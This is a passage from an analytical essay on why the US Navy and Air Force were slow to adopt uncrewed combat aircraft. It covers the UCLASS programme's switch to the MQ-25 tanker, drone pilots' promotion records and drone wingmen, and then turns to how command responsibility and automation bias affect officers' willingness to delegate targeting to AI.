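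Congress sided with Martinage. Representative Randy Forbes, who chaired the hearing, and Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, both pressed for a long-range strike aircraft. For 2016, Congress gave UCLASS more than twice what the Navy had requested and directed the service to build an aircraft that could penetrate defended airspace. ExecutiveGov puts funding for the strike aircraft at $350 million. In this dispute, elected civilians pushed for a more capable combat drone, while the Navy and some Pentagon officials held back.

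The argument delayed the contract to develop the aircraft by about three years, from 2014 to 2017, according to *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* (2016) by GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress.

### The switch to a tanker

In January 2016 the defense secretary's office told the Navy to build an uncrewed tanker instead of UCLASS, the planned combat drone. The budget published the next month dropped UCLASS, which surprised even the congressional committees that oversee defense spending, according to Aerospace America. The same budget added more F/A-18 Super Hornets, the Navy's main crewed carrier fighter, and brought forward purchases of the F-35.

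By 2017 the Navy had cut the drone's key requirements from seven to two, according to GAO's *Navy Unmanned Aerial Refueling System* (2017). It had to operate from a carrier and refuel other aircraft. Surveillance became a secondary task, and the Navy left weapons as a possible later addition.

A Navy spokesman probably overstated the saving when he said that the tanker would cost $1 billion less than UCLASS. The Navy had planned to spend over $3 billion on UCLASS through the 2022 financial year, but its figure of just over $2 billion for the tanker stopped at 2021. GAO's figure for the tanker, which included 2022, was almost $2.5 billion.

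### The case against the pilots

A strike drone would have competed with crewed fighters for their most prestigious mission, whereas a tanker extends their range. The Navy's choices from 2012 onwards therefore look like those of a service run by fighter pilots. Wickert compares them to how battleship officers first used aircraft.

Wickert reaches this conclusion by elimination. He argues that innovations fail because the technology does not work, because nobody funds the step from research to procurement, or because an organisation resists change. The X-47B had worked and Congress had offered money, which left resistance. But the X-47B had shown only that a drone could operate from a carrier, not that anyone could build a stealthy, long-endurance bomber for $75 million. The three categories also omit good-faith disagreement among officials over which aircraft to build, although the third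 does include disagreement over whether an innovation is needed.

Spataro and two colleagues argue that aviation leaders deliberately limit what carrier drones can do and delay them with long feasibility studies. Two of the three fly in Super Hornets themselves. Aviators made up 26 per cent of the Navy's admirals in 2015 and commanded five of its nine carrier strike groups when the article appeared. In one air wing studied for the article, graduates of the elite weapons and test pilot schools held nearly 52 per cent of leadership posts, though they make up about 20 per cent of all naval aviators. These figures suggest that pilots strongly attached to the cockpit are well placed to influence decisions, but they do not show that any of these officers weakened UCLASS. Spataro and colleagues also concede that aviators need not oppose drones.

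*Removed from the Cockpit* (Clark 2022), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, gives a reason why pilots might resist drones even if their jobs were not threatened. Naval aviators traditionally define themselves by sitting in an aircraft and physically flying it, and an officer who supervises a drone from a ship does neither. Clark applies two theories of how people understand their roles and the groups they belong to to the Navy's change from sail to steam, when engineers took control of propulsion from the officers who commanded ships and new symbols replaced those that had marked a seaman's skill. Clark finds that naval leaders made matters worse by ordering captains to prefer sail and by failing to give officers a new idea of their profession.

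The thesis recommends defining pilots to include people who fly remotely, naming aircraft without reference to whether anyone is aboard, and offering everyone involved a viable career. This advice is sensible if identity is the obstacle, but Clark's evidence that it is comes from a nineteenth-century case chosen because officers resisted. That case can show how resistance might work in naval aviation, but not how much there was in 2012 or whether it changed the UCLASS requirements.

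### Other explanations

**Cost** is the best-documented explanation for the 2012 change. The Pentagon's director of unmanned warfare attributed the reduced strike role to "fiscal realities", and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) said the change appeared to be budget-driven. But officials can also cite cost as an acceptable reason when they have other motives. Ronald O'Rourke, a naval specialist at CRS, told the 2014 hearing that the Navy had based its cost limit partly on the aircraft it already had in mind. The limit could then make any more ambitious design look unaffordable and close off debate.

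The programme ended even though Congress had provided extra funds for 2016. This is only weak evidence that money was not the sole obstacle, because one year of extra funding does not cover decades of building and operating an aircraft.

**Protecting the F-35C**, the carrier version of the F-35, is a plausible motive, since a long-range stealth drone would have competed with it for money and missions. The evidence is mostly circumstantial. The 2016 budget plan cut the drone's role and sped up F-35 purchases, but a Pentagon worried about a shortage of fighters could have done both for that reason alone. This motive is also hard to distinguish from pilot resistance, because an admiral would have made the same budget request whether he wanted to save the F-35C for its capabilities or because it has a pilot.

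The Navy did need tankers. Super Hornets refuel other carrier aircraft, which uses up flights and wears out the fighters. Navy officials in the 2010s commonly put refuelling at 20 to 30 per cent of Super Hornet flights from carriers. Mabus had listed refuelling among the drone's possible later jobs in 2014, so the Navy did not invent the idea as an excuse in 2016. But Congress had not asked for an uncrewed tanker, and the need for tankers does not explain why the Navy had already weakened the strike requirement in 2012. USNI Blog's *We won't be launching sharks with lasers on their foreheads* (2016) defends the tanker as a way for the Navy to learn to operate drones on a crowded deck with a simple aircraft before trying a complicated one.

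**Technical risk** also favoured starting with a less demanding role. The Navy had little experience of operating drones alongside crewed aircraft on a carrier, and GAO warned in 2015 that changing to a strike role would force the Navy to revisit its designs, technology and budget. The successful X-47B trials reduced the risk of landing a drone on a ship but did little to reduce the risks of a stealthy combat aircraft.

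**Disagreement over the mission** best explains the years lost between 2014 and 2016, because GAO traced the delay directly to it. Intelligence officers, as well as pilots, had a stake in the dispute. The Navy staff's information dominance branch, which handled intelligence, sponsored UCLASS and sent a witness to the 2014 hearing, and intelligence officers had reason to want an aircraft that could watch the sea all night. If they wrote the 14-hour requirement, the drone lost much of its striking power without fighter pilots' involvement.

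Internal drafts could settle much of this by showing who proposed the 14-hour requirement, whether aviators objected to earlier versions, and whether officials calculated the cost before or after they chose the mission. Interviews with the officers involved would also help, especially if they showed that admirals from outside aviation made different choices when given the same estimates. The public evidence, mainly budget documents, audits, hearings and the opinions of interested people, shows that officials worried about cost and disagreed about the mission. Pilot resistance remains a reasonable suspicion, and is strongest as an explanation of why the Navy did so little to defend a strike drone.

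The formal decision in 2016 also came from the defense secretary's office, not the Navy. If the Navy disliked the strike drone, it did not need to disobey civilians, because some of them had already reached a similar conclusion.

### Carrier drones in late 2026

The tanker is late. GAO's 2017 account of the Navy's plan implied that it would enter service between about 2024 and 2026. *Boeing Awarded LRIP Contract for MQ-25 Stingray* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Navy's version did not fly until 25 April 2026. The Pentagon approved production in May, and in September the Navy, which had already ordered 11 aircraft for testing, ordered three more for $562 million, with deliveries from 2029. *U.S. Navy's MQ-25A Stingray Unmanned Tanker Completes Second Test Flight* (Satam, 2026) reports a second flight in July.

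Fighter pilots had good reason to want this tanker, since it would take over refueling work and extend their range. Its delay suggests that carrier drones are slow to develop even when pilots stand to gain from them. They also appear to be expensive. The first production tankers cost about $187 million each, more than the $150 million the Navy once allowed for a pair of UCLASS aircraft. The figures are not strictly comparable, because early production is expensive and prices have risen since 2012, but the old limit still looks optimistic for an armed aircraft with any serious stealth.

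The MQ-25 has yet to begin its main carrier trials, more than 13 years after the X-47B first landed on a ship. Boeing's older demonstrator was aboard the USS *Nimitz* in June 2026, according to D'Urso's *MQ-25 Stingray Demonstrator Seen Embarked on USS Nimitz* (2026). In October the USS *Ronald Reagan*, at sea in the Pacific, controlled an MQ-25 by satellite at Boeing's site in Illinois, more than 2,100 miles away, according to Seapower Magazine's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026). The Navy's own version was still preparing for its first visit to a carrier in November, while Boeing and the Navy considered wider roles for it, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom*. Shephard's *US Navy's MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests* lists precision landing and flying in a carrier's airspace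 among the trials to come.

The Navy has meanwhile chosen another crewed fighter, the F/A-XX, which will begin replacing Super Hornets in the 2030s. On 29 September 2026 it awarded Boeing a contract for the aircraft worth more than $20 billion. *F-47 Maker Boeing Tapped for Navy's F/A-XX Sixth-Gen Fighter* (Losey, 2026) reports that the F/A-XX will be able to control armed drones of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft type. A decade earlier, the Navy's director of air warfare had imagined one F-35 pilot leading three drones. Spataro and colleagues had warned against such an arrangement, arguing that drones that need a crewed fighter nearby to supervise them can never threaten to replace it.

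Delays and funding disputes also held up the F/A-XX, the Navy's next crewed fighter, for years (Stone, 2026, *US Navy's next-generation fighter decision to be unveiled soon, sources say*), and the Pentagon at one point tried to freeze it (Trevithick, 2026, *Boeing Wins F/A-XX Next Generation Navy Stealth Fighter Contract (Updated)*). Since crewed aircraft face budget fights too, those over UCLASS may have had little to do with the lack of a pilot on board. Unlike UCLASS, though, the F/A-XX kept its combat role and won its contract. Even so, Rear Admiral Michael Donnelly, then in charge of naval air warfare, said in 2025 that it "could be our last tactical manned fighter".

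### A navy without carrier pilots

Turkey's navy has never flown fighters from ships, so it has no carrier pilots to argue for crewed aircraft. It planned to fly F-35Bs from its flagship, the *Anadolu*, until the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defence missiles. Turkey then adapted the ship for drones. The Turkish company Baykar landed an armed propeller drone, the TB3, on it in November 2024. Baykar also designed the Kizilelma, a jet-powered combat drone, to fly from the same ship. The Kizilelma first flew in December 2022 and shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile in November 2025.

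The pilot-resistance explanation predicts this, but Turkey also had few alternatives. The *Anadolu* has no catapults, and no country except the United States sells a crewed stealth fighter that can use such a short deck. Turkey originally planned to buy crewed jets, even though it had no carrier pilots to lobby for them. Losing access to the F-35 explains its turn to drones at least as well as its lack of carrier pilots does.

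## Do air force pilots resist uncrewed aircraft?

The US Air Force has bought hundreds of large armed drones, but for years it promoted the officers who flew them more slowly than almost any others. Pilots whose careers and standing depend on flying crewed aircraft could not ban drones that wartime commanders wanted, but they could influence who flew them, how the drone pilots' careers went afterwards, and how much the service spent on improving the aircraft.

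The main drones were the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper. A pilot, usually at a base in the United States, steers the aircraft by satellite while a second crew member operates its sensors. The pilot therefore still makes most of the decisions that a pilot in the cockpit would make.

### How the Air Force got the Predator

The Air Force's first reaction to the Predator was scornful. Robert Kinney and David Rayman, two officers writing in War Room, recount that Army, Navy and Marine pilots flew the aircraft's first combat deployment in 1995, and that the Air Force sent no pilots. When the Navy later briefed senior Air Force pilots on the Predator, they responded with "scoffing laughs".

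General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, tried to win control of drones from the Navy, and in October 1997 the Air Force took over the whole Predator programme. General John Jumper then pushed to arm the Predator, which made its first missile strike in Afghanistan on 7 October 2001. Both generals had flown fighters. Kinney and Rayman argue that the Air Force often invests in aircraft it dislikes when it fears losing a mission to another service. They cite the earlier example of the A-10, which the Air Force developed after the Army planned an attack helicopter.

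Civilian leaders also wanted drones for missions that crewed aircraft could not easily fly. Former defense secretary Leon Panetta recalled in a Hoover Institution podcast that Pakistan objected when the United States tried to use fighters or ground troops against al-Qaeda in its tribal areas, so President George W. Bush turned to drones. The Predator took little work away from fighter pilots there.

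### Promotion and training

Until 2010 the Air Force had no separate career for drone pilots. It borrowed pilots from crewed aircraft, and their squadron commanders chose which ones to give up. An Air Force document quoted in GAO's *Air Force* (2014) said that "lower quality pilots are generally sent" to drone squadrons. From 2006, drone pilots were promoted at a lower rate than the average for comparable officers on 20 of 24 promotion boards, and at the lowest rate of any career field on nine.

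This does not prove that the boards were prejudiced. If commanders sent their weakest officers to drones, a fair board would have promoted fewer of them. The Air Force gave Congress that explanation, but GAO found that the service had never tested whether flying drones in itself hurt an officer's chances of promotion.

Overwork probably hurt drone pilots' chances of promotion too. The Air Force's standard was 10 pilots for each round-the-clock patrol, but squadrons usually had 7 to 8.5, and at times only 6. One unit flew about 19,600 hours of combat missions in fiscal year 2013 and only 940 hours of training. Attending a military college in person was one of the two strongest predictors of promotion, and pilots in all ten of GAO's focus groups said they had too few chances for professional development.

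Poor prospects made recruitment harder. In 2012 the Air Force filled only 82 per cent of its training places for drone pilots but every place for pilots of crewed aircraft, according to Live Science's *US Air Force Facing Drone Pilot Shortage, Study Finds* (2013). The next year it recruited 110 new drone pilots against a target of 179. It could have offered a recruitment bonus but did not.

To help drone pilots win promotion, the Air Force secretary told promotion boards from 2008 to consider the strategic value of their work and to allow for career opportunities they had missed because the Air Force needed them elsewhere, according to Military Times' *RPA pilots in demand but losing out* (2013). Their promotion prospects improved more after the Air Force created a drone career in 2010 and officers trained for it began to compete for promotion. The figures below come from GAO's *Unmanned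 Aerial Systems* (2019).

| Promotion | Drone pilots | Fighter pilots | Bomber pilots | Transport and tanker pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To major, 2014 | 29 of 31 (94%) | 189 of 201 (94%) | 47 of 50 (94%) | 355 of 388 (91%) |
| To lieutenant colonel, 2017 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 75 of 90 (83%) | 18 of 23 (78%) | 143 of 199 (72%) |
| To colonel, 2016 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 32 of 51 (63%) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 34 of 65 (52%) |

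So few drone pilots were eligible for colonel that two more promotions would have closed the promotion gap. The shortage of staff jobs, which prepare officers for senior command, may have been a bigger handicap. In 2018 the Air Force had 83 such posts for drone pilots, about 3 per cent of all the posts it needed them to fill, and 330 for fighter pilots, about 8 per cent. Officials said this was because the career was new. That is plausible, but the shortage also meant that drone pilots would have few generals of their own to argue for them in budget disputes.

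Staffing took longer to recover than promotion rates. In September 2019 the Air Force had 1,320 pilots for 1,652 authorised Predator and Reaper posts, a shortfall of 20 per cent, according to GAO's *Military Personnel*. The Air Force could not yet calculate its usual retention rates for drone specialists because the career was too new. By May 2024 it had filled 115 per cent of its authorised drone posts and had stopped borrowing pilots from crewed aircraft, according to later updates to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017). Drone pilots were also accepting retention bonuses more often than other pilots. Any remaining stigma no longer seems to leave the drone force short of people.

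### Gates and the patrols

Robert Gates, who became defense secretary in December 2006, wanted many more drone patrols over Iraq and Afghanistan. In an April 2008 speech, he told Air Force officers that getting more surveillance aircraft into the wars had been "like pulling teeth", and blamed people who were stuck in old ways of working. He also recalled that in 1992, when he ran the CIA, the Air Force had refused to share the cost of a pilotless aircraft. Also in April 2008, he set up a task force to find more surveillance aircraft outside the usual budget process.

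In June 2008 Gates removed the Air Force secretary, Michael Wynne, and the chief of staff, General Michael Moseley. The official reason was the mishandling of nuclear weapons and parts, although both men had also clashed with Gates over buying more F-22 fighters. The new chief, General Norton Schwartz, had flown transport and special operations aircraft. The Air Force increased its continuous drone patrols from 33 in 2008 to 60 in 2015, and its drone pilots from about 400 in 2008 to about 1,350 in 2013.

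The Air Force had a reasonable case for going more slowly. Officials told GAO they had tried to refuse some requests for patrols because squadrons had too few crews, and that the Pentagon's Joint Staff had overruled some of these refusals. The exhaustion that followed suggests the warnings were honest. But the Air Force also decided how many drone pilots to train. Headquarters staff knew that the standard of ten pilots per patrol was probably too low but had not updated it because doing so was not a top priority. A service can thus help create the shortage it later gives as a reason for delay, without anyone intending to obstruct the defense secretary.

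### A medal for drone crews

In February 2013 Panetta, by then defense secretary, announced the Distinguished Warfare Medal for drone crews and cyber specialists who affected a battle from far away. It would have ranked above the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart, which troops can receive for bravery or wounds in combat. Veterans' groups and members of Congress objected, and Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, cancelled it in April before anyone received one. Since 2016 the Pentagon has instead let drone crews add a letter R, for "remote", to some existing medals.

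This dispute is weak evidence of how Air Force pilots view drone crews, though people often cite it as evidence of prejudice. The loudest critics came from outside the service, and many objected to the medal's rank rather than to recognising drone crews. They thought physical danger should count for more than effect. Drone crews can reasonably reply that danger is not the only burden of combat. A guest on the Mitchell Institute's *Podcast Episode 231* said that supporting troops under fire puts the same mental strain on a pilot whether the aircraft is crewed or uncrewed.

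### Who may fly?

The Army and Marine Corps let enlisted personnel fly drones, while the Air Force long insisted on officers. Its officials told GAO that officers were more suitable because the aircraft flew in complex airspace and sometimes fired missiles, but they had not formally studied using enlisted pilots. The rule narrowed the pool of recruits when the service was short of pilots.

In late 2015 the Air Force announced that enlisted personnel would fly the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone that largely flies itself. A year later Congress told the Air Force to use enlisted pilots across its drone force, but it kept armed drones for officers. Kinney and Rayman complain that it limited enlisted pilots to the Global Hawk, whose units already had more officers than they needed.

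But Congress may have misjudged the problem. Lieutenant General Robert Otto, then in charge of Air Force intelligence, said the service lacked instructors, not candidates. Training more enlisted pilots would not have helped much while the instructors were flying combat missions.

### One pilot, several drones

The best evidence that the Air Force resisted automation concerns software that would let one person control several drones. Scharre (2014), in *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution*, reports that Gates directed nearly $50 million towards improving it in 2010, but the Air Force did not comply. Officials privately called it an investment for the "decade after next". Early trials had overloaded the operators, which was a good reason to improve the controls, but the Air Force did not fund that work.

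The Army's Gray Eagle was nearly identical to the Air Force's Predator, but the two services flew them very differently. Gray Eagles took off and landed automatically, enlisted operators directed them from a console, and a new ground station was meant to let one operator control two at once. Air Force pilots wore flight suits and flew the Predator with a joystick. Scharre attributes the difference to identity, because flying is central to being an Air Force officer but not to being a soldier. But the Army insisted on sending its operators to the war zone, even though a study had found that flying some missions from the United States would provide more surveillance at little cost.

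Scharre worked on drone policy in the defense secretary's office from 2008 to 2013, so he is not a neutral observer. The Army's approach also had problems. GAO found that 61 of its 73 drone units flew less than half of the minimum training hours in 2015, and an Army review that year found that the drone units had more accidents than units with other aircraft. The comparison is still useful because the technology was so similar. The Air Force accepted uncrewed aircraft much more readily than software that would have reduced the number of pilots it needed.

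### Beliefs and service identity

Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald offer a broader explanation in *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025). They ask why some uncrewed weapons flourished in the United States while others languished, and cover mines, missiles and satellites as well as drones. According to New Books Network's *The Rise of Unmanned Warfare*, they draw on military writings, historical sources and interviews with senior decision-makers. They use process tracing, reconstructing a sequence of decisions to see whether a suspected cause was present at the right moments.

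They argue that two beliefs did much to shape American choices. One was that technology periodically revolutionises war and rewards whoever moves first. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's internal think tank for decades, spread this idea among officers and civilians who later became powerful. The other belief, which became common in the armed forces after Vietnam, was that the American public will not tolerate many casualties. Advocates of particular weapons used these beliefs to win funding, especially after a shock such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Each service then favoured the weapons that fitted its self-image.

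Schneider points out that the Air Force, though run by fighter pilots, has adopted uncrewed systems more readily than other services, but "in a way that propagates the core idea about strategic air power", as the Hoover Institution reports. Pilots' self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because it should have made the service one of the slowest to buy drones. According to Wes Hutto's review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, the book attributes the Air Force's readiness to insecurity about its independence, which led it to take on drone missions before anyone else could.

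The Air Force's insecurity about rival services fits the history of the Predator better than self-interest alone. An insecure service would rush to take over a new mission and then might neglect the people who carried it out, as the Air Force did. But insecurity could explain almost any decision in hindsight. The theory would be easier to test if it specified how serious a threat from another service must be before the Air Force responds.

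Reviewers have found other gaps. Hutto thinks wars drive much of the story and that *The Hand Behind Unmanned* overstates the influence of individual advocates. Carl Rhodes, who reviewed the book for the Australian Army, agrees that culture was a serious barrier but wanted more on wartime demand for aircraft like the Predator, which could watch a place for far longer than a crewed aircraft. Robert Coventry's 2026 review criticises the book for almost ignoring the CIA, which helped to pioneer the Predator. This omission is significant because the CIA has no fighter pilots to protect, so it would have made a good comparison.

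### Drone wingmen

Schneider also says services tend to return to familiar habits in peacetime. The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, armed drones that fly with crewed fighters, are a partial exception. The Air Force awarded the first production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril in June 2026 (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). Anduril's Ohio factory finished its first aircraft the next month (Stassis, 2026, *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*). In September the Air Force named the two models Vengeance and Fury (Stassis, 2026, *Vengeance and Fury*) and set a target of at least 500 aircraft by 2032. It also wants 500 new drones to replace the Reaper (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

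The two aircraft's designations, FQ-42A and FQ-44A, also show a change in status, since they combine the letter for a fighter with the one for an uncrewed aircraft. In 2014 an Air Force captain proposed an uncrewed fighter called the FQ-X, and Scharre thought it telling that the captain was a Reaper instructor and not a fighter pilot. About a decade later the Air Force was using the same two letters for aircraft it meant to buy.

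But the Air Force designed the programme around crewed fighters. In 2023 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall gave a planning figure of 1,000 drones, two for each of 200 new fighters and 300 F-35s. A fighter pilot can direct them, as in the F-22 trial, and the Air Force says a person will decide when the drones use their weapons. It is also still buying a new crewed fighter, the F-47.

Some good reasons for this arrangement have nothing to do with pilots' careers. An enemy may jam satellite links, and a nearby pilot can use a shorter, more robust link. Kreuzer, in *Examining Future Of Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles And Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, argues that states will want an identifiable person to answer for an attack, and that combat software cannot adapt as people do. The argument about adaptability has weakened now that AI has flown an F-16 in mock dogfights, but the argument about accountability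 does not depend on how well the software flies.

Drone pilots have also imagined crewed aircraft leading drones. *The Swarm, the Cloud, and the Importance of Getting There First*, by Blair and Helms, describes a future bomber flying in formation with seven small combat drones. Both officers had flown Predators or Reapers, and they wanted technology to amplify human judgement. In their scenario, though, a systems operator aboard the bomber controls the drones, so the person in command need not be the pilot.

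Resistance to uncrewed aircraft has therefore faded more clearly than resistance to replacing pilots. Change would be clearer if the Air Force gave up crewed fighters to pay for more drones, or routinely sent armed drones into defended airspace without a fighter to lead them. The second change might not require new aircraft, because the Air Force buys the drones' mission software under separate contracts (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). Three other firms were still competing to supply that software in June, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics*.

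## Does responsibility for mistakes make officers unwilling to delegate?

An officer who does not care whether an aircraft has a pilot may still hesitate to let software choose its targets, because someone will have to answer for the software's mistakes. But fear of blame could also push officers towards machines, if an officially approved system gives them an excuse when something goes wrong. No study has directly tested which effect is stronger. The evidence suggests that responsibility helps keep a human approval step in place, but does less to ensure that the person approving an attack examines it properly.

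### What commanders answer for

Command responsibility is the legal rule that commanders can be held responsible for subordinates' crimes if they failed to prevent or punish them. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains an early version. Article 87 requires states to make commanders prevent, suppress and report breaches by people under their control. Under Article 86, the fact that a subordinate committed a breach does not excuse superiors if they knew about it, or had information that should have led them to expect it, and did not take all feasible measures to stop or punish it.

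Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes such failures a basis for criminal conviction. Prosecutors of a military commander must show that:

1. forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime that the court can try;
2. the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly;
3. the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing the crime or were about to;
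4. the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it, or to refer it to the authorities.

The United States has ratified neither treaty but accepts the principle. An American military commission applied it in 1945 to the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops had committed atrocities in the Philippines.

This law is a bad fit for machines because they cannot commit crimes. If a drone mistakes a bus for a tank, no subordinate has done anything criminal that the commander could have prevented. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon did. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) also finds that the law on who is responsible for a mistaken killing has fallen behind the weapons.

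But the commander chose to use the machine, and the law can judge that choice directly. Attacking civilians deliberately is a crime whatever the weapon, and Article 57 of the Protocol requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military. A commander who knew that a drone confused buses with tanks, and sent it into a town anyway, might be liable even if no subordinate was guilty. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, identify a similar human choice behind Lavender, software that Israel used to propose targets in Gaza. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to check each target were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had accepted.

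The hardest case is an unforeseeable error by a weapon that had passed its tests. Criminal law would probably punish nobody, but it rarely punishes honest human mistakes either. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but charged none with a crime. Most officers therefore have more reason to fear for their careers than to fear prison. They also cannot pass their formal duties to software. US Army doctrine makes commanders the final authority on targets, and machines "do not inherit command responsibility", according to Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*.

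### Why blame could work either way

Suppose an officer cares only about avoiding blame. The officer will refuse to delegate when

*m × M > h × H*

where *m* is the chance that the machine makes a serious mistake, *M* the penalty the officer then pays, and *h* and *H* the same quantities for a human mistake. Say that people make four serious mistakes in 1,000 attacks and the machine makes two, and that a human mistake costs the officer 10 units. If a machine's mistake also costs 10, the expected penalty is 0.02 for using the machine and 0.04 for relying on people, so the officer delegates.

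If investigators consider it reckless to trust a machine, the officer's penalty for each of its mistakes might be 30 units. The expected penalty then rises to 0.06 units, and the officer refuses to delegate even though the machine makes half as many mistakes as people do. But if the officer can point to successful tests, senior approval and a military lawyer's advice, the penalty for each mistake might be only 4 units. The officer would then delegate even to a machine that made eight mistakes in 1,000, twice as many as people make.

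Real officers also care about winning and about the lives at stake. Still, the example shows that blame can slow the adoption of a good machine or speed up the adoption of a bad one.

One psychological finding suggests that officers may prefer not to delegate to machines. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results were the same. A commander who leaves a useful machine switched off may never have to answer for the lives it would have saved. This is less true in air defence, where a missile that gets through may kill the commander's own troops.

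Officers can also compromise by letting the machine propose an attack and a person approve it. This keeps much of the machine's speed and leaves someone to hold responsible, but that person may have little chance to spot a mistake. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the reputation of the machine and its makers.

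One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and operators thought this meant the valve had closed. They received much of the blame. The idea also fits a 2018 accident in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian and prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

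Such cases show that the nearest person can get the blame, but not how often this happens. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites studies in which people tended to blame the machine instead for a human-machine team's mistakes. Both could happen after the same accident, since colleagues may blame the machine while a court can punish only people.

Whether fear of blame discourages delegation depends partly on rank. A junior operator who expects to take the blame has good reason to demand more time and information, or to refuse the job. A general might find the same arrangement convenient, because it offers speed and puts someone else closest to the mistake. Since generals have far more say over what the armed forces buy and how they use it, responsibility that falls mainly on junior officers does little to slow automation.

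### How far officers trust AI

Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and future generals and admirals will come from this group. Each officer read nine scenarios in which the Army used a new AI-enabled technology in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilian deaths, and who regulated it. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

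Officers' average trust was 0.59 for the least precise technology and 0.70 for the most precise, a difference of less than half a point on the original scale. Using AI to collect intelligence raised trust by 0.07 compared with using it for strikes. They also trusted AI more when a person kept some control and when international rules governed it.

The result on international rules could support the second prediction. Lushenko suggests that broad oversight may help "diffuse accountability for unintended consequences", especially civilian deaths. But officers may have assumed that regulated systems are safer. The scenarios did not vary who would be punished for a mistake, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

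Officers' trust in a system may also be a poor predictor of whether they approve its use. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers can approve systems they do not trust. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reported that service members questioned the merits of teaming up with machines at all, although its average ratings for precision are above the midpoint of the scale. According to Kahn and colleagues, earlier work by Lushenko and Sparrow found that some military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how to use and oversee it.

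Some senior officers distinguish between AI that advises and AI that controls. Joseph Votel, the general who announced the punishments for the Kunduz attack, favours using AI to help select targets because it can search data much faster than people, according to Task & Purpose. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told the same outlet that the critical distinction is whether AI supports the process of finding and striking targets or controls it.

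### Do people simply follow the machine?

Keeping a person in charge achieves little if that person accepts whatever the software suggests. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice even when that advice is more reliable than one's own judgement.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested both in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Most then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. The experimenters told them the adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and described it as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

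According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew the most. This last group was small, since only 25 of the 9,000 people studied answered both test questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university.

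| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Agree that AI is more accurate than people, minus those who disagree | −7 points | +27 points |

The study's text gives lower rates for changed answers, 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public, but the ratio between the two groups is similar. On those figures, cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was human made little difference to the cadets.

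Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets calibrate their trust better than the public, perhaps because of their training. Their sensitivity to testing supports this, but their lower rate of changed answers is weaker evidence. With two possible answers, 52 per cent is close to guessing, so most of the public had little reason to stick to their first answer. Cadets may have changed their answers less often because they were better at recognising the aircraft. The public also took the test in 2022, before AI chatbots became widely used.

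Nobody in these experiments risked a career or a life, and the cadets' only reward was a few bonus marks for completing the survey. The results can therefore show which features make officers more willing to rely on software, but they are a poor guide to how often exhausted officers would overrule it in combat. Ramos, the Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan, had radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointing to the same enemy position. The order to fire was a mistake, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos took responsibility at once, and now thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions. Ramos argues for human judgement because of the limits of machines in close combat, rather than out of fear of blame.

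Researchers could test the two predictions more directly with a war game. They could tell half the officers that they would answer personally for a machine's mistakes, and the other half that the office that approved the machine would. If the first group used the machine less, blame would be discouraging its use. Records of how often real crews overrule their systems, before and after a public inquiry, would be even better evidence.

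### Patriot batteries in Iraq

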